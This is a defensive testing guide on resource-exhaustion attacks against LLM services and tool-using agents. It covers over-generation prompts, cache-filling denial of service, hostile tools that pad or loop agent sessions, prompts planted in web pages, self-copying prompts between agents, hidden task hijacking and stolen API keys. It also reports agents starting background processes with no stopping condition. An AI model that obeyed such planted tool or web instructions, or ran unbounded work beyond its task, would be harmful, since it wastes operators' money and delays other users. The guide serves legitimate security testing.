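Attackers may not need any of these techniques. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *NaturalSloth* that natural-sounding instructions for impractical and meaningless tasks consistently caused excessive output across a wide range of open and commercial models, so an attacker only has to be able to send a message. Chen and colleagues used several AI agents to expand a set of requests written by people. Combining the requests with jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, made the effect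 stronger. The finding is about output length, so a tester still needs a load test to learn how such requests would affect a particular service.

*BenchOverflow* tested nine types of plain request on nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a limit of 5,000 output tokens. The models reached the limit most often when a request specified an enormous length or asked for text that takes unusually many tokens to write, such as long lists of numbers in words. They rarely reached it on ordinary chat requests.

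These results seem to contradict the 2024 finding that plain instructions produced fewer than 2,000 tokens. One reason is probably that newer models can write longer answers. The type of request also matters. When Li and colleagues added phrases such as "Answer it endlessly" to ordinary questions, the average answer from Llama3-8B grew to only 619 tokens. A request for a thousand separate items gives a model much more to write than a question with a short answer does.

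A refusal doesn't always save money. Another model classified 82% of Qwen3-4B's answers to requests that specified an enormous length as refusals. Some of these refusals still ran almost to the limit, because a model may decline and then explain itself at length or do part of the task anyway. Testers should count the tokens in refusals too.

### How one long request delays other people

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are most efficient when they process many requests at once, so serving software groups requests into a batch and generates the next token for all of them together. With continuous batching, a new request can join as soon as another finishes, so a short request doesn't have to wait for the longest one in its batch.

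The requests still share memory. For every token in a request, the server stores intermediate results in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The cache grows with each new token, and in a simple set-up the request holds its share until it ends. If the input has P tokens, the answer has L tokens and the server generates v tokens a second for each request, then

memory × time ≈ (P + L/2) × L/v

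When the input is short, an answer 20 times as long uses about 400 times as much of the server's cache over time, because it takes up about 20 times as much memory for 20 times as long. For example, suppose a server's cache holds 200,000 tokens and the server generates 50 tokens a second for each request. Customers send two short requests a second and get 500-token answers. About 20 of these requests run at once, and they take up 5,000 tokens of cache in total. An attacker who sends ten requests a minute and gets 10,000-token answers has about 33 running at once, and they take up about 167,000 tokens. The attacker sends under 8% of the requests but uses 33 times as much of the cache as all the customers combined.

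Long requests slow others down even before the cache is full, because the GPU must reread the stored results for each new token. When the cache fills up, new requests have to wait. The server may also interrupt a running request to free its memory, then redo the lost work later.

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* studied these effects with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and argues that long answers alone barely delay other people. In its first experiment, 16 requests shared one GPU, and other people's requests took only 3% to 5.7% longer when half to three-quarters of the requests were hostile. But the paper's main experiment produced much longer delays for the model Qwen3-8B:

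| Attack | Average wait for the first token | Wait exceeded by 1% of requests | Times the server interrupted a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.27 s | 0 |
| Engorgio, which delays the end marker | 0.12 s | 0.24 s | 0 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s | 58.05 s | 1,104 |
| ExtendAttack, which disguises text so that the model has to decode it | 0.85 s | 11.90 s | 538 |
| Fill and Squeeze with plain requests | 11.05 s | 400.13 s | 618 |
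| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s | 408.86 s | 524 |

The wait grew only when the server ran out of memory and began interrupting requests. So the claim that long answers are harmless holds only while the cache has room.

In Fill and Squeeze, the paper's own attack, the attacker first fills the cache with requests for long answers, then sends shorter ones to keep the server at the point where it interrupts and repeats work. The attacker can't see the cache, but can estimate how full it is from the pauses between tokens in the answers they receive. Timing requests this way didn't always help. On a model derived from DeepSeek R1, Fill and Squeeze with plain requests raised the average wait to 5.31 seconds, while ExtendAttack alone raised it to 13.29 seconds.

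The results also depend on how busy the server is. In a replay of a real service's daily traffic pattern, with half the traffic hostile, the average wait was only 0.14 seconds at the quietest time and 0.21 seconds at the busiest. With eight GPUs, delays stayed short until there were about 80 normal users at once, then grew quickly. A server that passes a test at a quiet hour could therefore still fail at its daily peak.

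### A load test with mixed traffic

A load test should measure how long ordinary users wait while somebody else sends requests that take a lot of compute. The tester needs a separate copy of the server with the same software and settings, or the operator's permission to use the real one at an agreed time. A company that rents access to a model shouldn't run this test on the provider's shared service without the provider's consent.

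1. Choose a fixed set of normal requests from past traffic, with the times at which they arrived. Send them at those times in every run, even if earlier answers are late. A test program that waits for each answer before sending the next request will slow down with the server and hide part of the delay.
2. Run the normal requests alone at quiet, average and peak levels. Repeat each run several times to see how much the waiting time varies.
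3. Add expensive requests in steps, such as one, five and ten a minute, without removing any normal ones. When *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* varied the share of hostile requests, it kept the total rate constant, so the normal traffic shrank as the attack grew. This probably made the attack look weaker.
4. In a separate run, add the same number of extra normal requests instead. Any difference between the two runs comes from the type of request, not the number.
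5. Stop the attack and measure how long the normal users' waiting time takes to recover.

For the normal requests, the tester records the wait for the first token, the time between later tokens, the total time, and the share that fail or time out. The server's records should show how full the cache is, how many requests are waiting and how often the server interrupts a request. As with costs, the test report should include the maximum and a high percentile as well as the average. In one of the paper's runs, the average wait was 1.07 seconds although only 1% of requests waited longer than 0.56 seconds, which can happen if a few requests wait a very long time.

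### A test suite for the model

Load tests are expensive, so it makes sense to find the worst requests first by testing the model alone. Each expensive request needs a normal one that differs mainly in the feature under test:

| Expensive request | What it tests | Matched normal request |
|---|---|---|
| A question about a very long document | Long input | The same question about the relevant page |
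| A list with a thousand items | Long answer | The same list with ten items |
| A story with no stated ending | Whether the model chooses to stop | A story of one page |
| A large puzzle with many checkable steps | Hidden reasoning | A small puzzle of the same type |
| A question about a document that contains a decoy | Reasoning that somebody else has caused | The same question and document without the decoy |
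| A question with a suffix found by automated search | Failure to stop | The same question without the suffix |

The tester runs these requests with the product's real instructions, chat format and output limit. They also test every reasoning level that customers can select, since a model that is safe at its default level may not be safe at its highest. A second set of runs with a higher output limit shows whether the model stops by itself or only because of the limit.

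Tests also need to use the product's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. *ThinkTrap*'s prompts produced longer answers at higher temperatures, but the success rate of LoopLLM's prompts on GLM4-9B fell from 84% at a temperature of 0.6 to 61% at 1.2.

Feiglin and colleagues ran 100 prompts of each type four times, which is reasonable for a first test. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave answers of similar length each time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often varied by more than 1,000 tokens. The 5,000-token limit may explain part of that consistency, because answers that reach it all have the same length.

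The tester should then run the worst prompts again, at least 16 times each, and report only the new runs. Some prompts will have looked bad in the first pass by chance, so including the first runs would exaggerate the result. A search for new prompts also needs a fixed budget. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) argues for comparing attacks under the same query-only access, since an attack that needs access to the model's internal calculations may not threaten a closed service.

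### Telling a hard request from an attack

Length alone is a poor test for an attack because legitimate requests can also use many tokens. Liu and colleagues found that models used an average of 12,338 reasoning tokens on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and only 1.56 times as many on their strongest attack. Normal lengths also differ between models. GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens on the ordinary chat requests in *BenchOverflow* and Claude Sonnet averaged 310, so a threshold of 1,000 would flag many of GPT-5's normal answers.

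A more reliable test is to compare the compute a request uses with the compute the user's task needs. The tester removes the suspicious part, such as a puzzle in a document or a strange suffix, and runs the request again. If the answer is just as good and compute use falls by more than it usually varies between runs, the removed part caused the waste. This works for OverThink and LoopLLM, where the extra text contributes nothing to the answer.

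When there is nothing to remove, the tester looks at the output. If the answer drifts off the task or repeats itself until it reaches the limit, the model or its settings are at fault, whoever sent the request. An answer of any length counts as legitimate if it stays on the task and stops normally.

Many of the requests in *NaturalSloth* and *BenchOverflow* would pass this rule, because a request for a thousand quiz questions could come from an attacker or from somebody who writes quizzes. Only behaviour over time can distinguish the two, for example if one account sends hundreds of such requests and closes the connection before reading the answers. The operator has to be able to handle a single request of this kind from either sender, so the suite should report the resources each request uses without trying to guess the sender's intention.

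### What scanning tools check

Some automated security scanners include tests for denial of service. *Denial Of Service*, a documentation page for Giskard's scanner, lists two. One tries to make an AI agent produce an excessively long response or use too much computing. The other, which resembles ExtendAttack, sends a disguised question with instructions for decoding and answering it, and checks for long or slow responses.

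Such tests are cheap enough to repeat after every change of model or instructions, and a failure gives the tester a good starting point. A pass is much weaker evidence, because neither of Giskard's two tests measures how long other users wait, and neither description mentions decoys in retrieved documents. A scanner that checked only the visible answer would also miss OverThink, because o1's answers on one set of questions stayed at about 70 tokens while its hidden reasoning grew thirteenfold. The tester should check whether a scanner reads the provider's token counts and how many times it repeats each prompt.

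## Testing agents that use tools

An output limit caps the length of one answer, but an agent starts a new answer every time it calls the model. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, an agent that makes 20 calls can produce 100,000 tokens. If the host keeps each output in the history, it also resends the earlier outputs with every later call, which adds up to 5,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 950,000 tokens of input. Long tool returns add more. A model that does well on single requests can still be expensive inside an agent, so the tester has to run the whole loop.

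### A tool that delays its answer

Zhou and colleagues altered ordinary tools by changing only the text that the model reads, such as the instructions for filling in a request. An altered tool requires a step number and long filler text with every request. It returns a message that the job is in progress and that the agent must send the next step. If the agent shortens the filler, the tool returns an error with an instruction to send the full version. After a set number of steps, it returns the same result that the original tool would have returned immediately.

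The researchers tested six models on 464 tasks from the ToolBench and BFCL benchmarks. The attack multiplied average output by between 65.5 (Seed-32B, from 1,298 tokens to 85,037) and 658 (Mistral Large). The server stopped each answer at 16,384 tokens and the attack aimed for six tool calls, which together allowed about 98,000 tokens. The highest average, 90,298 tokens, was 92% of that. The increases therefore depend heavily on the limits the researchers chose, and more tool calls would probably have made them larger.

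In the same tests, models produced much more output when the attack could trigger extra calls. A decoy puzzle like OverThink's, which is limited to one answer, never raised a model's average output above 13,053 tokens. A hostile tool that the researchers wrote by hand raised it to between 32,853 and 71,032. The handwritten tool worked less often than the version optimised by automated search, but it would be a good starting point for a tester who has no optimiser.

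Checking only the final answer misses this attack because the tool eventually returns the right data. The filler is in the agent's requests to the tool, which customers normally don't see. The share of tasks with both a successful attack and a correct answer was 2 to 19 percentage points below the normal success rate. This share excludes correct answers from runs where the attack failed, so accuracy may have fallen less. An evaluation that scored only the answers would have passed most of these sessions, even though energy use rose roughly 100- to 560-fold.

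Whether a user notices filler tool calls depends on the interface. Dong and colleagues found that OpenClaw shows every tool call in chat apps such as Telegram. Its terminal display shows only the agent's progress messages, and a scheduled job shows nothing.

### Sessions that keep going

Zhang, Xia and colleagues distinguish three ways someone who controls what a tool returns can raise the cost: making later inputs larger, getting the model to write longer outputs, and getting the agent to make more calls. They tested six attacks on six model families in 243 runs, which included ordinary sessions for comparison. The table covers 78 sessions for which they had list prices, drawn from a slightly larger set.

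| What the tool returned | Main effect | Sessions | Mean cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding and a request for another call | Larger inputs | 16 | $1.43 | $3.40 |
| Padding in changing formats and sizes | Larger inputs | 14 | $1.18 | $2.99 |
| Small results at first, then large ones | Larger inputs | 19 | $0.53 | $0.72 |
| Growing results that report low confidence | Larger inputs | 14 | $0.34 | $1.37 |
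| Requests for long analyses | Longer outputs | 3 | $0.29 | $0.81 |
| Results that send the agent to another tool | More calls | 3 | $0.48 | $1.07 |
| Ordinary results | None | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |

The last row is only a rough baseline, because the ordinary sessions had a different task. The table is also a poor basis for ranking the attacks, since two of them have only three priced sessions each.

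Total input depended heavily on how long the session lasted. On the model Llama-3.3-70B, all nine runs with constant padding ended within two turns, and their total input averaged 22.6 times that of the first call. The attack that started with small results averaged 385.7 times on the same model. One of its five runs accounts for most of that average, but the attack's median of 113.2 was still well above the median of 39.8 for constant padding. An attack that looks weaker at first can therefore do more damage if the agent keeps running.

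Across 24 combinations of attack and model family, the average factor and the average number of turns had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the combinations rank in the same order on both measures. This is partly arithmetic, because every call adds its input to the total. When the researchers cut off 44 recorded attacks after two to four turns, the gap between the more and less affected model families shrank from about 4 times to 1.5 times. A tester who stops every run after a few turns could therefore miss most of the difference between a vulnerable agent and a fairly safe one.

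### Detours, loops and other people's work

An attacker who doesn't control any of the agent's tools may still be able to lure it to a web page. In *OTora*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) planted a short text that led the agent to open such a page. The page contained a hard problem and an instruction to keep reasoning at length. It stayed in the agent's history, so it also affected later steps.

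*OTora* tested agents for shopping, email and operating-system tasks. With the older model Llama 3.1 70B, the attack made an average shopping task take 325 seconds instead of 30 and use 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens, with no loss of accuracy. Across all the models and agents, the factor ranged from 5.1 to 10.8. The paper's plain-language summary calls a shopping agent that takes several minutes to add an item to a cart "effectively broken".

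These figures describe what happens after the agent has opened the page. The planted text got the agent to open it in 39% to 58% of cases when the researchers had only ordinary access to the model, and in 89% to 95% when they could see its internal calculations. For the shopping agent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the text led to the page in up to 58% of cases and the page took effect in 82% of those, so up to about 48% of attempts worked from start to finish. If those runs used 5.1 times the normal reasoning tokens and the rest used the normal amount, the average would be about 3 times normal. A tester should report both the average, which determines the bill, and the higher figure, which determines how long an affected customer waits.

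Several tools can also work together to trap an agent in a loop. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built 14 hostile tools on three MCP servers. The tools led agents to repeat work, refine it unnecessarily or follow distractions. Each call looked normal on its own, but together the calls formed a cycle that raised token use by up to 142.4 times. Settings meant to make the model more concise didn't reliably prevent the loops. A tester who reads the log one call at a time could miss such a cycle, and should also search for repeated sequences of tools and nearly identical requests.

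In another kind of attack, the agent does useful work for the attacker. In *LeechHijack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that does its advertised job but adds an unrelated task to its output. The agent solves that task too, using the victim's compute, and still gives the user a correct answer. The attack worked in 77.25% of cases on average across four model families, and used 18.62% more resources than normal.

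An increase that small is hard to detect from totals. If sessions varied as much as Smékal's coding runs, the tester would need about 47 normal and 47 hostile runs to detect it. Planting a task with a distinctive answer and searching the log for that answer is quicker. The tool in *LeechHijack* also behaves normally until a chosen trigger occurs, so checking tools only at installation isn't enough.

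An attacker may also steal a resource that a key unlocks. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) points out that an agent can refuse to reveal a key but still use it to carry out an outsider's request. An agent can therefore pass a test of whether it keeps its keys secret and still let other people spend money through it.

### Why realistic tests give smaller factors

Dong and colleagues added a delaying tool like Zhou's to a full OpenClaw installation running a paid model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked the agent for the latest BBC headline. An ordinary session used about 28,000 tokens of context. With two hostile versions of the tool, the agent used 125,000 and 190,000 tokens and returned the right headline, while with a third it used 249,000 and failed. The paper reports that token use rose by a factor of 6 to 7 when the agent succeeded and 9 when it failed, but its token counts give a factor of only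 4.5 for the milder of the two successful versions. The figures are rough because the paper gives only one result for each version.

They look small next to 658, but much of the gap arises because Zhou and colleagues counted output tokens. OpenClaw's output rose from about 425 tokens to 14,000 in the successful versions and 28,000 in the failed one, or about 33 and 66 times normal. The factor of 66 is close to the lowest one from the simulator.

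| Attack | Setting | What the researchers counted | Attack compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying tool | Simulator with one tool per task | Output tokens | 65.5 to 658 times |
| Looping tools | Three tool servers, several models | Tokens | Up to 142.4 times |
| Problem on a web page | Agents on benchmark tasks | Visible reasoning tokens | 5.1 to 10.8 times |
| Delaying skill | Full OpenClaw installation | Output tokens | About 33 to 66 times |
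| Delaying skill | Full OpenClaw installation | Context tokens | 4.5 to 8.9 times |
| Padded returns | Paid models, equal number of calls | Cost after cache discounts | 0.88 to 1.31 times |

A full installation also has a higher baseline, because it loads long instructions and tool descriptions before it does any work. Dong and colleagues also asked for less filler and fewer steps than Zhou and colleagues did.

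The remaining difference comes from how the agent could respond to the attack. In the simulator, it had only the hostile tool. In OpenClaw, Gemini made mistakes while writing out a sequence of 1,000 numbers, then wrote a one-line program to generate it. This cut its output from about 1,000 tokens per request to about 30.

But access to other tools can also make an attack drain more resources. In the failed version, Gemini treated the skill as faulty, then tried the original skill, searched the web, stopped stuck processes and tried again. This took more than 11 minutes, whereas the more demanding of the successful versions took less than two. A simulator with only one tool would have missed the time spent on these recovery attempts.

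A simulator is therefore useful for finding which hostile instructions a model follows and for trying many variants cheaply. The factors it produces are poor estimates of the actual bill and can be too high or too low. The tester should rerun the most effective variants on a full copy of the agent, with its real instructions and all its tools.

### A procedure for testing an agent

A small experiment by Zhang, Xia and colleagues is a good model for such a test. They gave GPT-5.5 the same document-search task in eight sessions and changed only how the returned text was padded. Two sessions had normal results, two had about 400 extra tokens in the first result, and two had the same padding in every result. In the remaining two sessions, the host removed the padding before the next call.

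Padding in the first result added 404, 407 and 404 tokens to the second, third and fourth calls, so the host sent the same text to the model three times. Padding in every result added 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens to the same calls. Removing the padding eliminated the increase. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions. Eight sessions are enough to show how the extra tokens accumulate, but not to estimate an average loss.

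The same approach works for other agents:

1. Choose several real tasks and write down what a correct result looks like. Fix the model version, instructions, limits, history rules and full set of tools. Even harmless tools can affect the baseline, because, as Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* explains, some combinations lead to longer runs and higher token costs.
2. Replace one tool with a copy that the tester controls, and leave everything else unchanged. The copy has the same name, description, request format and usual response time, and it replays real results. Use it in the normal runs too, so that the only difference is the hostile content.
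3. Prepare hostile versions that pad the results, ask for long outputs and ask for more calls. Include one that starts with small results and one that behaves normally for several sessions first.
4. Use a separate test account with a hard cap well above the limits under test. If a run reaches this cap, report its cost as "at least" that amount.
5. Alternate normal and hostile runs, start a new session for each, and vary which version goes first. Let the agent decide whether to use the tool, and keep the runs in which it doesn't.
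6. Log every model call and tool request, with its time, size, cost and result. Also record which agent made it, whether it was a retry, and why the session ended.
7. Compare the host's log with the provider's usage records and the copied tool's own count of requests. Zhang and colleagues found unexplained jumps in the input counts of two of their eight sessions. They left those counts out of the comparison but kept the task results.

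Hostile tool descriptions and padded results need separate tests. The tool in *Beyond Max Tokens* changes its own description, and an operator could notice or block that change. But a tool can also return padded results without changing the description the operator approved.

For the online shop, the tester would build a copy of the parcel service. In normal runs, the copy returns a delivery date after one lookup. In hostile runs, it always returns a message that the status is updating and the agent should check again. If the agent stops after three lookups, the customer's question costs $0.30 in fees instead of $0.10. If it uses all 20 calls that the host allows for one message, the fees come to $2. The real service might send the same message during a fault, so the shop should fix any weakness the test reveals, even if it trusts the service.

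### Failing tools and retries

The copied tool should also be able to reject every request, respond too late, return damaged data, or work only every second time. Occasional success is worth testing because it gives the agent a reason to keep trying. The tester measures the resources the agent uses until it stops, including any it uses on other tools while looking for a way round the fault.

The copy's request count is especially useful because it includes retries that the host's counter may miss. If the copy receives more requests than the host recorded, the tester has to find out whether each extra request also triggered a new model call, since a model call and a tool request can differ greatly in price.

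### Work that passes between agents

When one agent can hand work to others, the log needs a shared job number so that the tester can add up their total usage. Suppose each agent may start three more, and this can happen at three levels. One job can then involve 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. If each may make 20 calls, the job can make 800 calls without any agent exceeding its own limit. To test this, the tester can give the first agent a task that splits naturally into parts, then have the copied tool suggest further parts.

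Agents can also keep each other busy by exchanging messages. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied deployed agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and files, and found that they could fall into conversation loops that used up resources. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes an attack called CORBA, in which a prompt copies itself from agent to agent and causes repeated exchanges.

A basic test uses two agents that each have to acknowledge every message. The tester sends one message and records whether the exchange ends, what ends it and how many calls it takes. To test messages that spread from agent to agent, the tester needs an isolated group of agents with no access to outside accounts.

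### Processes left running

Work started in a session can continue after the session ends. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. Dong and colleagues cite OpenClaw users' reports of misconfigured automations that used 5.7 million tokens overnight, with no attacker involved.

The tester can give the agent a task that invites continued work, such as sending a message when a parcel arrives. After the agent replies, the tester looks for running programs, scheduled jobs and rented servers, then checks again an hour later and the next day. The tester can also check whether closing the chat, completing the task or removing the user's access stops them.

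A leftover job can become expensive even if each run is cheap. A job that runs every five minutes runs 288 times a day. At $0.02 a run, it costs $5.76 a day, or about $173 in 30 days. If each run opens a new session, a per-session limit doesn't apply to the combined cost, so the tester has to look for the total in the account's usage records. In OpenClaw, each model call also includes the instructions of every enabled skill, even those the agent doesn't use. The tester can measure the effect by enabling a skill with very long instructions and running a task that doesn't need it.

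## Checking accounts, keys and billing

A key is a secret string that a program sends with each call so the provider knows which account to charge. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, coined the term LLMjacking for running models on a victim's account with stolen access. The agent tests don't cover this threat, because the thief's calls bypass the host and its limits.

Filtering prompts wouldn't help either, because the prompts are mostly ordinary. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that about 95% of the recorded prompts were for role-playing. One user was a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a project on chatbots.

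Many thieves resell the access through a gateway that spreads customers' requests over a pool of stolen keys. Sugue describes one such service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and shifted almost $1 million in costs to one company. Thieves find keys in public code repositories, among other places. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, handled cases in which a gateway was using exposed credentials within minutes.

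### Observed charges and estimated maximums

The Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant based their November 2026 warning, including its report of charges over $100,000 in a day, on incidents that Mandiant had investigated. Muncaster (2026) adds in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that charges reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Unit 42 also reports nearly $1 million in charges before discovery. These charges were observed, but they probably aren't typical of such thefts, because companies tend to call in incident responders when losses are large.

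A small Polish taxi dispatch company described its loss in a forum post, *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026). Its account received 1,041,183 requests in 90 minutes one night in July, and about a third of them failed. The charge averaged about 1.3 cents per request.

Sysdig's well-known figures are estimates. The first, from earlier in 2024, assumes that a thief uses the full quota for the model Claude 2 in four cloud regions for a whole day:

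500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

Sysdig's estimate of $46,080 a day uses a price halfway between the input and output prices. It isn't a true maximum, because the same formula would give $69,120 if all the tokens were output. Sysdig later raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day because the newer Claude 3 Opus cost more. The similarity to Google's figure is a coincidence, since Google's came from actual charges. Sysdig observed 61,000 requests in three hours but didn't report their cost.

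Request counts are a poor measure of losses. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider slowed them down. CrowdStrike did not report the final bill.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, using honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do to them. The decoys imitated AI servers that were open to the internet, often with no password, so most of these attackers didn't need a stolen key. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, probably as a way into company networks. The study shows that attackers constantly search for unprotected servers,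 but not how many real ones they find or what the victims pay.

Sysdig, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Pillar Security, which employs Cohen and Fogel, all sell security products. Google sells security services and the kind of cloud accounts that thieves abuse. The taxi company has no product to promote but is disputing a bill.

According to Shivam, the most common type of harmful effect on AI systems in CrowdStrike's data was "cost harvesting", which means deliberately running up a bill. The label doesn't establish that the attackers wanted to hurt the victim financially, because Cohen and Fogel used the same category, from a MITRE catalogue, for criminals who resold access for profit.

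### Six checks

1. Find every key, including the keys for paid tools. They may be in code repositories, shared folders, build systems or developers' computers. The online shop's parcel service has a key too, and a thief who made one lookup a second with it would cost the shop $8,640 a day. Unit 42 recommends replacing long-lived keys with ones that soon expire, and accepting calls only from the company's own network where the provider allows this.
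2. List what each key may do. The shop's agent may need only one model, so a short request to a more expensive one should fail. Leaving a service switched off isn't enough, because Sysdig saw attackers try to activate models themselves. Administrator keys need the most protection. A single request with one can delete an organisation's hard limit, as OpenAI's *Spend Limit* shows, so the host should never hold one.
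3. Check the quotas for each key and project. In Google's Gemini API, the service through which programs call its models, keys have no billing settings of their own. Two products in one project therefore share a cap. If a quota applies separately in each region, the tester should add the regions together, as Sysdig did. The provider may also raise a ceiling automatically. Google's *Billing* lists monthly caps of $250 for new paying accounts and at least $20,000 for the highest tier, and Google upgrades accounts as they grow older and spend more.
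4. Find out whether each limit stops calls or only sends an alert.
5. Find out how old the spending data is. A provider may enforce its cap with quick estimates but take much longer to publish the actual costs. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* gives a delay of sometimes more than 24 hours for the latter. A shut-off script that an operator builds on the billing report would be just as late.
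6. Check whether credit refills itself. A prepaid balance limits the loss only if it can run out. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* explains that automatic refills are on by default during set-up, while a monthly limit on them is optional. The chief executive in Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, had a balance that refilled by $1,000 whenever it ran out, and he noticed only when he looked at his usage over dinner.

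The tester can look for a thief who spends too slowly to reach any limit by comparing the provider's usage records with the host's log. Any call that appears only in the provider's records came from outside the host. This comparison requires detailed records, and Sysdig saw attackers turn off some of the logging, so any change to the logging settings should trigger an alert.

### What a delay costs

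The loss from a stolen key is the spending rate multiplied by the delay before the calls stop. The accounting agent that went wrong without an attacker spent roughly $50,000 an hour. At $50,000 an hour, a 15-minute delay costs $12,500. The table compares this rate with two others, assuming the thief keeps making calls.

| Spending rate | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 a day (Google's cases) | $694 | $1,042 | $100,000 |
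| $13,946 in 90 minutes (the taxi company) | $1,550 | $2,324 | $223,136 |
| $50,000 an hour | $8,333 | $12,500 | $1.2 million |

The delay includes the age of the data, the time until somebody reacts, and the time until the provider rejects the key. A hard cap removes only the wait for a person. If the taxi company had set a $1,000 cap that took effect ten minutes late, it could still have lost $2,550, which is the $1,000 cap plus $1,550 spent during those ten minutes.

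Warnings before the cap help mainly against slow theft. At the taxi company's rate, a thief's spending would rise from 80% to 100% of a $1,000 cap in about 77 seconds. Rate limits, which restrict how many requests or tokens an account can use per minute, are more useful against theft this fast because they reduce losses throughout the delay. Under the quota in Sysdig's estimate, a thief could spend only $8 a minute in each region, or $80 in ten minutes.

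Charges can also appear to continue after the attack ends. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who saw charges rise by $200 in 20 minutes after deleting every key. The keys may still have worked, or the billing system may have been catching up. The tester can tell which is happening by sending a request with a deleted key.

### What providers offer

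The three providers in the table all let customers limit spending, but the limits cover different parts of an account.

| Provider | Limits | Alerts | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monthly, per organisation or project; the customer has to turn on enforcement | At amounts the customer chooses | For used credits, only after confirmed unauthorised use or a billing error |
| Google (Gemini API) | Monthly, per project; Google also caps the whole billing account | At 50%, 80% and 100% of a cap set in Google Cloud | None for prepaid credits, except when the customer switches to paying afterwards |
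| Anthropic | Per workspace, which is a subdivision of an organisation's account | Per workspace | None for purchased credits |

According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, calls continue after a spending alert but fail when an enforced limit takes effect. OpenAI says spending can go slightly over the limit, but doesn't specify a maximum delay in enforcing it. Google says its Gemini project caps can take up to about ten minutes to take effect, and that long-running agent sessions and batches of requests can also exceed them. The customer pays for the overrun. These caps aren't available to accounts that pay by invoice, so a large company may have less protection than a small one.

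A Google Cloud spending cap covers one service in one project, and calls already in progress when the cap is reached still finish. If somebody lifts the cap after it has stopped the service, the cap stays off for the rest of the month unless they raise its amount. A tester should therefore check whether the cap is on, as well as its amount.

Anthropic applies the organisation's limit to any workspace without its own limit, so an attacker with one stolen key could use up the whole allowance. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a monthly cap for each workspace. Once a workspace reaches its cap, Mistral rejects further requests until the next billing period or until the customer raises the cap.

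Refunds are a poor substitute for a cap. Unit 42 reports that victims have very little chance of recovering the money. The taxi company says that one Google team flagged its project for abuse, but the billing review found "no evidence of abuse". A company hit by the document-service attack would probably have an even weaker claim, because its own agent made the calls with its own key.

### Overspending on purpose

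A setting called a limit may not stop spending. In *Project limits not being respected*, an older post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that budgets had changed from hard limits to notifications. OpenAI now offers enforced limits again, and a tester can check whether one works for a few dollars.

Classmethod's *I tried setting up a spending limit in Claude Enterprise* describes a simple version. The author, who works for a Japanese IT company, set a limit of $3 and received a notice when spending had reached $3.13. An overrun of 13 cents looks harmless, but a thief who spends much faster could go much further over the limit during the same delay. The test therefore needs to measure time as well as money:

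1. Create a separate project with its own key, a cheap model and a cap of $5. Copy the production project's other settings. Use a separate billing account if possible, and turn off automatic refills. On Google's prepaid plan, an empty balance stops every project on the billing account, so a test on the production account could interrupt the real service.
2. Write a script that sends ordinary requests at a steady $0.50 a minute, and make it stop by itself at $15. Without that second limit, a cap that doesn't work would turn the test into the accident it is meant to prevent.
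3. Run the script until the provider refuses the calls or the script reaches $15. Keep the error messages. OpenAI uses different codes for a project limit, an organisation limit and an empty balance, as OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains. If a rate limit stopped the calls, the spending cap remains untested.
4. Record who received an alert, when it arrived and what it said. Google Cloud sends its alerts to billing administrators and project owners, and the customer can't choose other recipients. The list may include people who have left the company and omit the person who can revoke the key. What staff do with an alert needs a separate exercise.
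5. Wait for the final costs, then divide the overrun by the spending rate. If the calls cost $9 in total, the delay was ($9 − $5) / $0.50 = 8 minutes. At the taxi company's rate of about $155 a minute, the same delay would add about $1,240 to the bill.
6. Raise the cap so that calls work again, then delete the key and measure how long it takes for them to fail.

The tester should repeat the run at a different time and a different rate, because the delay may vary. If the product uses batches or long agent sessions, the tester should also start a batch or session when spending is just below the cap, to see how much it can spend after ordinary calls have stopped. Even if the test succeeds, the tester should check the production project, because its cap may be higher, switched off or missing.

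## Testing caps and other defences

A provider's spending cap usually covers a whole project for a month, so one customer or one session can use up everybody's allowance. The operator therefore needs smaller limits closer to the agent, along with defences that make each session cheaper or share capacity fairly. Each of them leaves something open:

| Defence | What it limits | What it leaves open |
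|---|---|---|
| Maximum input length | The cost of reading in one call | More calls |
| Maximum output length | The length of one answer | More calls, and sometimes hidden reasoning |
| Maximum number of calls | The length of a session | The price of each call |
| Maximum growth between calls | Sudden padding | Slow padding |
| Money per session | The cost of one job | More sessions |
| Money per user | The cost of one account | More accounts |
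| Money per organisation | The total bill | Who gets to use the budget |
| Money per hour | The speed of the loss | Slow, steady losses |
| Fair sharing of a server | How long other users wait | The bill |
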